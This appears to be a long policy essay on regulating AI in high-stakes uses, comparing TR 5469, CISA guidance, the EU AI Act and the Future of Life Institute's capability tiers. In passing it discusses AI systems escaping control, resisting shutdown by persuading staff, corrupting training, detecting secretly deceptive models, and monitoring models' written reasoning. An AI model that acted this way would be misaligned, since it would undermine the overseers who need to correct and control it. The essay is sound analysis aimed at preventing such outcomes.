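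Let ρ be the most harm that one bad decision can do if the AI behaves well afterward, and let k be the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining can take a given decision into account. The AI can then do about ρk of damage before it is corrected. Christiano wants the AI to fall short of a well-behaved system by at most a constant times ρk√T over T decisions. Quadrupling the number of decisions only doubles this limit, so the allowed shortfall per decision shrinks over time.

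Suppose that a bad letter from the office chatbot costs the company at most £100 (ρ), and that staff retrain the chatbot after every 5,000 letters (k). Then the most the company can lose between retrainings is ρk, or £500,000, which it could survive. For a controller that can black out a country with one mistake, ρ is billions of pounds, so good average performance offers little reassurance.

The best argument for allowing trained models outside restricted uses is probably that people can wait for strange cases to turn up and then train on them, so nobody has to prove in advance how the models will behave. In a restricted use, a failure could be catastrophic or irreversible, so people need that assurance beforehand.

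The limit has been proved only for convex learning problems, a simple class that excludes neural networks, though Christiano argues informally that networks would do about as well. Retraining also requires a good measure of what people want, which Christiano regards as the main unsolved difficulty.

The definition also requires that the world's AI systems be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize control of resources from people. No single company can guarantee this. Even a model deployed for office work could violate the condition by acting outside its assigned task.

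### When small stakes add up

Even if each permitted use is low-stakes, a critic can object that there will be millions of them. A million independent systems that each fail on one day in a million would average one failure a day. So would a million copies of one model that have the same failure rate but always fail together. With the independent systems, about 37% of days would pass without any failure, and a day with ten or more would come roughly once in 25,000 years. The copies would run without failure for about 2,700 years on average, and then all million would fail at once. Testing one system from each group would not reveal this difference.

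Under IGEM's formula, the tolerable frequency of an accident falls in exact proportion to the number of deaths, so a million accidents with one death each are as bad as one accident with a million deaths. The worst day can still matter more than the average day because damage often grows faster than the number of failures. If a model controls a car charger that draws 3 kilowatts, its failure barely affects the grid. But if a million such chargers switch on together, demand jumps by 3 gigawatts, about the output of two or three large reactors, and the grid may collapse.

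Real copies of a model would fall somewhere between the two groups, because they receive different inputs and many mistakes depend on the input. They could still fail together after a faulty update, or if an attacker sent all of them the same input. For conventional equipment, IEC (2010) gives a method for estimating how common causes affect hardware failures, and the FAA asks for specific studies to support any assumption of independence. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs often failed together, so copies of a single program should do so more often.

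The FAA calls a failure "extremely improbable" only if nobody expects it during the working lives of all aircraft of a given type. A regulator could similarly assess AI by asking what would happen if every copy of a model failed together. Using a model in one car charger would then be permitted, but that use might become restricted if the model spread to a million chargers.

Harm can also build up slowly. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. AI could still do great damage, because things could get worse in "a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". Suppose a planning model cuts the grid's spare capacity by half a per cent every month. Nobody would call one cut catastrophic, and the company could easily reverse it. After ten years, though, 45% of the spare capacity has gone, and new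 power stations take years to build.

*Low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of personal research notes, describes a starker case, in which a catastrophe needs a hundred preconditions, none harmful alone. On Christiano's definition, the first 99 steps do almost no harm, since an AI that behaved well afterwards would stop there, but the last step is catastrophic, so the setting correctly counts as high-stakes. However, a regulator who looked at each step separately would approve the first 99 and might not recognise the hundredth as catastrophic.

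### Four hard cases

In medical triage, staff decide which patients a doctor should see first, and a mistake can kill. The death is irreversible for the patient, but the hospital can learn from the mistake and improve its average, much as it would in a low-stakes setting. Whether the failure counts as irreversible therefore depends on whose loss matters. If the patient's does, as most people would probably agree, triage should be closed to trained models. A nurse who re-examined everyone in the queue every fifteen minutes would make many mistakes repairable, just as a flight crew can make a failure less severe. Closing triage to trained models could also cause deaths if the staff made more mistakes than the model.

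Credit decisions look much safer, since a lender can reverse a wrongful refusal and pay compensation. But the mistakes are hard to find. Someone refused a loan never gets the chance to repay it, so the lender's records don't show which refusals were wrong, and retraining on those records won't correct them. If many banks use the same model, a person it wrongly rejects may have nowhere else to borrow. The banks might also all cut lending in the same week, which could start a recession. A single lender's model is therefore close to low-stakes if the lender sometimes checks its refusals by other means, but a model that most lenders share is not.

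A head of government might use the same chatbot to polish a speech and to interpret a missile warning. Putting "advice to leaders" on the restricted list would cover both uses, even though only the second could start a war. Interpreting missile warnings clearly belongs on the list. The leader makes the final decision, but that is little protection if there are ten minutes to make it and nobody can check the advice. A good average record is little protection either, because a leader faces very few such decisions and may not survive a bad one. The difficulty for a regulator is that the user can switch from one use to the other at any time by asking a new question.

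AI that builds more AI is the hardest of the four to classify. Each change to the code may be small, and engineers can undo it, but a flaw may pass into the next model before anyone notices, and from there into the tools people use to look for flaws. In Christiano's terms, k grows with every generation that inherits the flaw, and correction itself may stop working. The severity also depends on what the new system will do, which its builders may not know yet. A cautious regulator would treat a development tool as seriously as the most dangerous thing people might build with it, unless someone checked the product independently. By that rule, an AI assistant that helped the grid company's engineers write code for the breakers would need the same scrutiny as the breakers.

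## Drawing the line by use

The EU's AI Act already lists two of these four hard cases, emergency triage and scoring people's creditworthiness, as high-risk uses. It doesn't list AI that builds more AI, and it doesn't apply to military systems, such as a program that interprets missile warnings.

Any regulator who draws the line by use needs a list of this kind, and must also decide what to demand of the systems on it and who settles doubtful cases. Safety engineers, security agencies and EU legislators have each produced an answer, but their answers differ on some of the systems that matter most to the grid company.

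### Distance from a safety function

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that engineers usually call TR 5469, contains the most detailed scheme. It offers guidance but imposes no requirements. India has adopted the identical text as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

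The scheme starts from safety functions. A safety function is an action that keeps equipment in a safe state, or returns it to one, when a particular dangerous event happens. Opening a breaker during a fault is an example. Engineers give each AI system a usage level, based on how close it is to a safety function, and a technology class, based on how well they can check it.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the grid company |
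|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | A trained model decides when a breaker opens |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but cannot make its decisions automatically | A model checks the breaker's sensor for signs of wear |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A language model helps write the breaker's software |
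| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that cannot make decisions automatically | A language model helps write the sensor check |
| C | Has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A forecasting model's errors overload lines, so breakers have to act more often |
| D | Has no part in the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two | The office chatbot runs on a network with no route to the breakers |

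A technology belongs to Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards. It belongs to Class II if those standards are not enough but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gap. It belongs to Class III if nobody knows of such methods.

Training does not by itself put a system in a worse class. Engineers may treat a trained model as Class I if they can analyse and verify its parameters. Neural networks usually fall into Class II or III because their parameters are too complex to understand, but the ordinary code that runs them can still be Class I. The scheme is therefore consistent with Dalrymple and colleagues' view that a system should be judged by whether people can check it, regardless of how it was made.

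Engineers then combine the two scales. They can use Class I technology at any level by following existing standards. Class II technology needs extra requirements at levels A1 to C. For Class III technology at those levels, the drafters knew of no way to reduce the risk enough. At level D, existing standards suffice for all three classes. A system at level D may also keep learning while it operates, which the scheme rules out at the other levels. Whether engineers can use a model that nobody can analyse therefore depends on whether its use belongs at level D.

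For Class II technology, engineers have to work out the extra requirements themselves. For each of three stages (gathering data, learning from it, and producing outputs), they choose the properties they want, then methods that might achieve them, then criteria for accepting the result. For a breaker model, they might require recordings of every known type of fault, a network that stays accurate when a sensor drifts, and a response within ten milliseconds on the breaker's own processor. They must then argue that meeting all the criteria leaves only a tolerable risk.

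The scheme has a large gap. IEC 61508 recommends that engineers first design a hazard away, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. TR 5469 covers the protective devices but acknowledges that it provides no method for AI that contributes to the basic design or to the information users receive. If the grid company's staff had a language model write the emergency manual, TR 5469 would give them no method for checking it.

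### A borderline case at a hydrogen terminal

TR 5469 does mention AI that helps human supervisors, for instance by simulating the consequences of each possible decision. The text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted classifies such aids as level C or D without specifying which, and a Class III model's admission depends on that distinction.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI system that forecasts hydrogen leaks on ships taking on compressed hydrogen as fuel, but leaves automatic shutdown to a conventional controller. If hydrogen leaks into a closed room, a group of small neural networks estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings. A statistical model then forecasts how the gas will spread and how uncertain the forecast is. Operators can use the forecast to act before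 the gas becomes dangerous. If they don't, the controller shuts down the whole operation once hydrogen reaches about 4% of the air, the lowest concentration at which it burns.

Flehmig and colleagues put their system at level D because the shutdown works whatever the AI predicts. Level C seems a better fit, because the forecasts are meant to help operators avoid a shutdown, and the standard example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. At level C, the neural networks would have to meet extra requirements if they were Class II, and there would be no known way to approve them if they were Class III.

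The practical difference may still be small. Suppose that leaks require a shutdown ten times a year and that the shutdown fails once in a thousand attempts. Then one leak a century goes unchecked. If good forecasts let operators stop nine leaks in ten early, that falls to one in a thousand years. If bad forecasts wrongly reassure operators and double the number of shutdowns needed, it rises to one in fifty years. Bad forecasts would therefore do real harm, but the harm is limited because the shutdown still works 999 times in 1,000.

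This gives regulators a good reason to be lenient with advice when an independent safety function covers the same hazard. The grid company's breakers protect its lines against overload, so a schedule that overloads a line does limited harm. But the breakers can't supply electricity that the company failed to arrange.

TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, may settle such cases. According to Flehmig and colleagues, in October 2026 it was still a committee draft, and no finished standard covered the use of AI in safety-critical systems.

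### Layers of an industrial network

The nine agencies behind CISA's December 2025 guidance sorted uses by their level in the Purdue model, a common way of dividing industrial networks into layers. Sensors and motors are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, the software that supervises a single process at level 2, and site-wide supervision at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Small predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5.

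The agencies describe this as common practice but do not make it a rule. They come closest to a prohibition when they write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings. They reason that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can invent facts.

The agencies are more relaxed about small predictive models. One of their level 1 examples is a lightweight model that helps a controller keep a process in a known safe state. Under TR 5469, that use might well be level A1, the most demanding level. The agencies seem to worry more about the kind of model, while TR 5469 starts from what the model is used for.

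Where AI actively controls equipment, the agencies advise companies to keep a person involved and to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation. They also prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent connection back in. An inspector could check fairly easily whether such a connection exists. All of the advice is voluntary.

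It is much harder to tell whether a model makes a safety decision or only supports one. The agencies list recommendations to operators among the uses of AI at level 3. They also warn that operators who rely on AI may overlook safety information that it misses and may forget how to run the plant by hand.

Suppose one in 1,000 recommendations from the control room's model is dangerous, and the staff catch nine out of ten of these. Then one recommendation in 10,000 leads to a dangerous action. If several years of good advice make the staff less careful and they catch only half, the rate rises to one in 2,000. The staff have gradually handed the decision to the model, although nobody has changed the software or the official description of its use.

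### The European list

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) and the Act itself describe two ways a system can count as high-risk. One is that the system is a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or medical device, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale.

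The other covers only particular uses within the areas in the Act's Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox lists these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Triage and credit scoring come under essential services.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the obligations for all these systems, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing the technical standards that would show companies how to comply, and in setting up national authorities to assess them.

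Once the obligations apply, the provider of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document and log its operation, make human oversight possible, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and security. A neural network that nobody understands could meet all of these conditions. The Act also bans a few practices, such as making sexual images of real people without their consent, but it doesn't reserve any use for assurable designs. The Act offers some support for P1, since legislators did manage to write a list, but it provides little evidence about P2 or P3.

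The list is also less definite than it looks. In critical infrastructure, only safety components are high-risk. The amended definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and any whose failure endangers them. According to the preamble, the provider determines the intended purpose. A system intended only to assist users, optimise performance or automate a task has no safety function.

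The European Commission has published draft examples of which systems are high-risk, many of them about electricity. A system that forecasts demand is not high-risk if other equipment handles the core safety functions. A system that warns the control room of a coming outage is not high-risk either, because the operators decide what to do and a false warning does not cause an outage by itself. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas summarises the test as whether a system directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes systems that only inform or optimise.

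The Commission's classification of one model depends on the word "directly". The model forecasts imbalances between electricity supply and demand for the next fifteen minutes. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead the company and electricity traders, affect the stability of the grid and disrupt the supply, but it classifies the model as not high-risk because it sees no direct link to harm. Yet a large blackout can kill people, so the model seems to be a component whose failure endangers them. P1 concerns how bad a failure could be, regardless of the number of intermediate steps.

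Two other examples are hard to tell apart. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a system that detects anomalies in a grid's data is high-risk if it monitors critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown. In another of the Commission's examples, the same kind of detection is not high-risk if its purpose is to let an operator check the anomalies or to help the company improve its operations later. A company could use one product for both purposes.

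The provider makes the first decision in such cases, and may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even in a listed area. It must then document its reasons, register the system and show the assessment to the authorities if they ask. Cuatrecasas notes that systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the final guidelines are due by the end of 2026.

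### The grid company under two schemes

The grid company would get quite different answers from TR 5469 and the AI Act.

| System | TR 5469 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that opens breakers | Level A1 | High-risk |
| Language model that helps write breaker software | Level B1 | Probably not high-risk |
| Demand forecast for the control room | Level C if its errors can overload lines | Not high-risk in the Commission's draft |
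| Cameras with AI that guard a substation | Level D if separate from safety functions | High-risk in the Commission's draft |
| Model that ranks job applicants | Level D | High-risk |
| Chatbot that drafts letters | Level D | Not high-risk |

The disagreement over job applicants is the easiest to explain. TR 5469 deals with physical harm to people and the environment, while the EU also wants to protect people's rights. A regulator worried about catastrophe could leave recruitment off its list of high-stakes uses without contradicting either.

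Under both schemes, a trained model in a breaker needs close attention. The company could install the model under the AI Act after meeting the obligations for high-risk systems, but if the model were Class III, the company would have no accepted way to install it under TR 5469.

The most worrying disagreement concerns the language model that helps write breaker software. The AI Act regulates AI systems, and the finished breaker would contain only ordinary code. The model would be a general office tool, so the Act's high-risk rules would probably apply to neither. TR 5469 covers development, but a list that names only the systems in operation will miss the models used to develop them.

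### Proposals for stricter rules

Some researchers want to exclude certain technologies from high-stakes uses. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, argued in 2025 that governments should prohibit generative AI in weapon control. Generative models can produce false outputs that look convincing, and in a weapon such an error could kill civilians or friendly troops. Her proposal covers only one technology and one use, so it would still allow conventional guidance software in weapons and chatbots in military offices.

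A ban on letting a language model fire a missile would be fairly easy to define. It is less clear how the ban should treat a model that ranks possible targets for an officer to approve, since the officer may have no time to check the ranking, just as a head of government may have no time to check a missile warning.

For safety-critical fields, Carchidi's paper of March 2026 favours hybrid AI, which would combine trained models with hand-written programs that reason by explicit rules. Such a system might keep some of a language model's flexibility and the reliability of a planner like the one that solved every block-stacking puzzle. But the planner guarantees a correct plan only for the problem it receives, so if the language model misread an engineer's email, the plan would be for the wrong task.

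In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that people can read. She criticises the common practice of building a black box and then adding a simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model matched the black box in every case, nobody would need the black box; otherwise the explanation is sometimes wrong, and the user can't tell when.

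Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate. One example compares a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS may draw on more than a hundred pieces of information, but the rules predicted new arrests about as well on data from Florida. Rudin explains that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

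Rudin derives from this a rule that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. P2 is therefore part of the rule, because the restriction applies only where it doesn't reduce performance. But someone has to look for the interpretable model, and a company that sells black boxes has little reason to look hard. Rudin therefore suggests a weaker alternative, that anyone who introduces a black box must also report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

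The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), which responds to demands for explainable AI in general rather than to Rudin's paper. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they have long treated mood disorders with lithium without fully understanding it. Theories about why treatments work have often been wrong. When knowledge of causes is this poor, London argues, measuring a system's accuracy can matter more than being able to explain its results. London would still limit each system to the tasks it has been tested for.

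London and Rudin disagree less than they seem to. London has no reason to prefer a black box when a readable model is equally accurate, and Rudin's rule permits a black box when it is more accurate. They mostly disagree about how often black boxes are more accurate, which probably depends on the data.

For data that fits in a table, such as age, blood pressure and test results, later evidence supports Rudin. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 medical studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, a simple statistical method whose results people can read. Machine learning had no advantage on average in the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. It did better in the other 137, where the methods were weaker.

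The evidence from medical imaging is more favourable to London. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with help from a neural network. Radiologists with the network found 244 cancers, against 203 in the standard group, and had 44% less reading to do. A hospital that refused all black boxes might therefore have missed some cancers, although the trial didn't test whether a readable model would have done as well.

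London's argument also depends on being able to measure accuracy. Screening found five or six cancers per thousand women, so a trial of 80,000 could detect a difference. No practical trial could measure accuracy for a breaker that may fail only once in ten million faults, or for missile warnings, which are rare. Triage accuracy, like that of breast screening, can be measured in a trial. A regulator could reasonably allow a black box with good trial results in triage, even though some triage mistakes kill, and still demand stronger evidence for the breaker.

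### Which boundaries are sharp

Regulators can draw a fairly sharp line around actuators, the devices that move or switch something in the physical world. An inspector can trace wires and network permissions to check whether a model's output can open a breaker without anyone's approval. Protective functions also have clear boundaries, because engineers have already listed them in the safety case and given each an integrity level. A list limited to actuators and protective functions would be enforceable and would cover the grid company's breakers, but not the software tools used to write the breakers' code unless the regulator also included development, as TR 5469 does.

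The line around advice is much less clear, since a recommendation can have as much effect as a command if the person who receives it always agrees. A regulator could take the staff's vigilance into account, as the FAA does with a flight crew's, and the company could measure it by planting dangerous recommendations and counting how many the staff accept. If they rejected all 300 planted recommendations, the company could be 95% confident that they accept fewer than one in a hundred. However, staff who know about the test may be more alert than usual, and the company would have to repeat it as their habits changed.

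Planning is even harder to classify by use. The control room's schedule for tomorrow produces a clear result within a day, and breakers protect the lines if the schedule is wrong. A model that advises on which power stations to build over the next ten years controls no equipment and has no safety function, so it would be unrestricted under both TR 5469 and the AI Act. If its advice is bad, the company may not find out until the country runs short of electricity.

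## Drawing the line by what a system can do

The planning model falls outside both lists because of the job it does. A regulator could close this gap by judging the model on what it can do, regardless of its job. A powerful general agent would then face the same requirements whether it planned power stations or drafted letters.

The reason for such a rule is that a machine's job limits the harm it can do only if the machine can't do much else. A breaker can do little else, but an agent that can write software, deceive people and carry out long plans could do serious damage from an ordinary office account. Unless somebody can rule that out, P4, the premise that people can keep trained models from causing catastrophes in permitted uses, fails. A capability rule is meant to preserve P4 by removing such agents from permitted uses.

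The job still matters because it partly determines what an agent can access. An agent with no internet connection and no way to run code is less dangerous than the same agent with both. But office work may require email, a browser and permission to run programs, so an agent in a low-stakes job can still have a lot of access.

### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

The Future of Life Institute sorts AI systems into tiers using three factors. A system is strong in autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks or take complex actions in the real world without much human oversight. It is strong in generality if it has a wide range of uses, does things its makers didn't train it for, and learns new tasks well. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. A system's tier is the number of factors in which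 it is strong, except that systems using very large amounts of computation are automatically in tier 4.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No strong factor | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One strong factor | Nothing | National authorities audit the system and try to make it misbehave |
| 2 | Two strong factors | The developer registers with its national authority | Authorities approve an assessment that bounds the risk of major harm |
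| 3 | All three | The authority approves a safety and security plan | Authorities certify a formal verification of the system |
| 4 | Over 10^27 operations in training, or over 10^20 per second in use | Ban until countries agree to lift the limit | The same ban |

The requirements rise from audits to quantitative bounds to proof. The institute models tier 2 on nuclear power, where it says American regulators approve a plant only if a study puts the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives a limit a hundred times looser, saying that American regulators require reactor designs to keep core damage to less than once in 10,000 years. Developers can't currently show that a language model meets either limit.

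In tier 3, the proof must cover cybersecurity, a kill switch that nobody can remove, robustness to malicious use, and a guarantee that the system will never resist being turned off. Engineers can probably specify a switch that cuts the power to one machine. Specifying "never resist" is much harder, because an agent could resist by persuading the staff to leave it on. Robustness to malicious use is hard to specify for the same reason as the rule against helping terrorists build biological weapons. So even an excellent theorem prover would not be enough to meet the tier 3 requirement until somebody worked out what to prove.

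The ceilings in tier 4 are easier to apply. A data centre running at the limit for use would take 10^7 seconds, or about four months, to perform as many operations as the limit for training allows. But the institute doesn't specify whether the limit for use covers one copy of a model or all copies together. If it covers all of them, a legal model could become illegal as more people use it.

Having two ceilings is sensible. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that many laws assume AI advances through ever larger training runs, while companies have increasingly improved their models by letting them reason for longer during use. But neither ceiling accounts for better algorithms, which let a developer build a stronger model with the same number of operations.

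### Where current models fall

The institute put AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, in tier 1 because it is better than any human at one task but neither autonomous nor general. It put OpenAI's o3, then a new reasoning model, in tier 2. The other rows below apply the institute's criteria to more systems.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
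| Trained model that opens a breaker | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
| GPT-4 | Weak | Strong | Weak | 1 |
| o3 | Weak | Strong | Strong | 2 |
| Car that drives itself as well as an expert | Strong | Weak | Strong | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, working as an agent | Strong | Strong | Strong | 3 |

Under the tiers, the breaker needs only an audit, although it would be among the first items on any list of restricted uses. A regulator who adopted the tiers would therefore have to keep the existing safety rules for grids, aircraft and similar systems.

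The last row matters most. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the leading public models in November 2026. Both are clearly general, since the institute already counted GPT-4 as general. They are also stronger than o3, which it counted as intelligent, so only their autonomy needs new evidence.

The evaluation organisation METR measures something close to autonomy. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, a month after the institute published its tiers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months.

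There are good reasons to doubt that these figures carry over to ordinary work. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

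The models still belong in tier 3. Naam's ratios are for a different success rate than METR's 27 hours, so combining them is crude, but dividing 27 hours by 41 still leaves 40 minutes of skilled work, which is a task with many steps. The institute also sets a low threshold, counting trading bots as strongly autonomous. A company could cite Epoch AI's results to argue that its model is not an expert across a broad range of tasks, but the same argument would have kept o3 out of tier 2.

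A company might have more success by pointing out that autonomy depends on the software around a model as well as on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra might count as tier 2 in a chat window, where a person reads every answer before doing anything with it. But a customer could turn it into a tier 3 system by writing a short program that fed its answers back to it and carried out its commands. To prevent this, the regulator would have to classify each model by the most autonomous system anyone could easily build from it, which would put the leading models in tier 3 however their makers sold them.

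The definition of autonomy also needs work. The institute lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, as both general and intelligent. MuZero also plays the many steps of a game without human help, so the criteria, read literally, would count it as autonomous and require a formal proof that it is controllable.

### What would remain legal

Nobody can formally verify the leading models, so the institute's rule would take them off the market. The grid company could not use one even to draft letters. Moving down a tier wouldn't help much, because nobody has a sound bound on the risk of major harm from a model like o3 either. That leaves tier 1, where a general-purpose model is allowed only if it is weak in both autonomy and intelligence. In practice, the company's chatbot could be only about as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

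The proposal is then close to a general ban on unproved systems, at least among general-purpose models. Its supporters may accept that, since the institute's stated aim is to stop anyone from building AI that people can't control. But the proposal loses the main attraction of the division, which was that restricting a few dangerous uses would preserve most of AI's benefits.

The institute replies that "Tool AI" made for specific problems can provide almost all the benefits people expect from general AI. Its examples include safer roads, better cancer diagnosis, new medicines, pandemic prevention, education and energy. If the institute is right, a ban on general agents would sacrifice few of the benefits people expect.

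The reply depends on what counts as a tool. The institute defines Tool AI as AI that people can control with as much assurance as its tier requires. By that definition, a fully general agent would be a tool if somebody proved it controllable, so the claim that tools supply most of the benefit could be true even if narrow tools supplied very little. The claim is relevant here only if it is about narrow systems.

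Drawing the line by capability works well for several of the examples. AlphaFold, which helped win a Nobel Prize, and the network in the Swedish breast-screening trial are both narrow. Self-driving cars are in tier 2, but developers have a realistic way to meet its requirement. American roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles driven. By the earlier formula, about 240 million representative miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a car is no worse than that, and a large fleet can drive that far. Nobody can do the equivalent for a general-purpose model, because nobody knows what a representative sample of its uses would be.

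Education is a weaker example. A good personal tutor has to explain whatever a pupil asks about, from fractions to the French Revolution, as well as a teacher would. That makes it general and intelligent, so it would be in tier 2 with o3 and would need a bound that nobody can supply. Programming and office work also involve varied and unpredictable tasks. The institute doesn't estimate how much of AI's value lies in such work. Epoch AI's finding suggests that the loss from giving up the best general models might be moderate at present, since they don't yet meet its standard for employees, but the loss would grow as the models improved.

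The institute also expects AI to write software along with proofs that the software meets its specification. A machine can check the proofs, so people would not have to trust the AI that wrote them. This is probably the best use for a powerful model that nobody understands, and it would supply assurable designs for the restricted uses. But the strongest models for the job are in tier 3, and the rule forbids deploying them without the required proof, which they lack. The institute doesn't define deployment. If using a model inside the company that built it doesn't count, the model could write verified software there, but it could also help build its successor with nobody outside the company checking.

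### Requiring safe-by-design methods above a threshold

Wasil and colleagues propose requiring developers of advanced AI to show that each of several risks is below a limit set by a regulator. Their illustrative limits are one in 100,000 for AI escaping human control and for AI-enabled biological weapons, and one in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. A real limit would also need to specify a time period. If one in 100,000 were an annual limit, the risk over a century could reach about one in 1,000.

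Developers could support their case with evidence about a model's behaviour, its internal workings or the way they built it. In one test of internal evidence, developers receive a set of models that behave identically on the chosen inputs and must identify the secretly deceptive ones by looking inside them. This test avoids the weakness of behavioural tests, but it can't reach the suggested limits by itself, because a perfect score on a hundred independent models shows only that the method errs less than about 3% of the time.

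"Safe-by-design" methods, which carry mathematical guarantees from the start, would provide evidence about how a system is built. Wasil and colleagues hope for a method that is as powerful as deep learning and takes no more time or resources, but they think it would more realistically take more. If researchers found a safe-by-design method, they write, governments might have to require it for every model above some level of capability.

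Wasil and colleagues would require proof only if a safe method existed, while the Future of Life Institute would require it now and expects the demand for it to drive innovation. A government that followed Wasil and colleagues would know roughly how burdensome its rule would be before imposing it, because the safe method would already exist. Until such a method existed, a developer would still have to show that the risk of losing control was below the limit. If the limit were one in 100,000, developers could not show this with current methods, and the leading models would be just as illegal as under the institute's tiers.

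### Perplexity as a yardstick

Both proposals need a measure of capability that can support a legal limit. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to give each possible next token, a word or part of a word, a probability. If it gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text, and its perplexity is e raised to that average. Lower values of both are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time.

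Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but he does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within each limit until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed such limits a week later, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

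Perplexity has an advantage over the institute's ceilings on computation because it reflects more efficient pretraining. A developer that finds a more efficient method gets a lower perplexity from the same number of operations.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reproduces Kaplan's figures, which compare loss with an index of overall capability.

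| Model | Approximate pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A law that banned any model with a loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The problem looks worse over a longer period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI's curve shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in those years.

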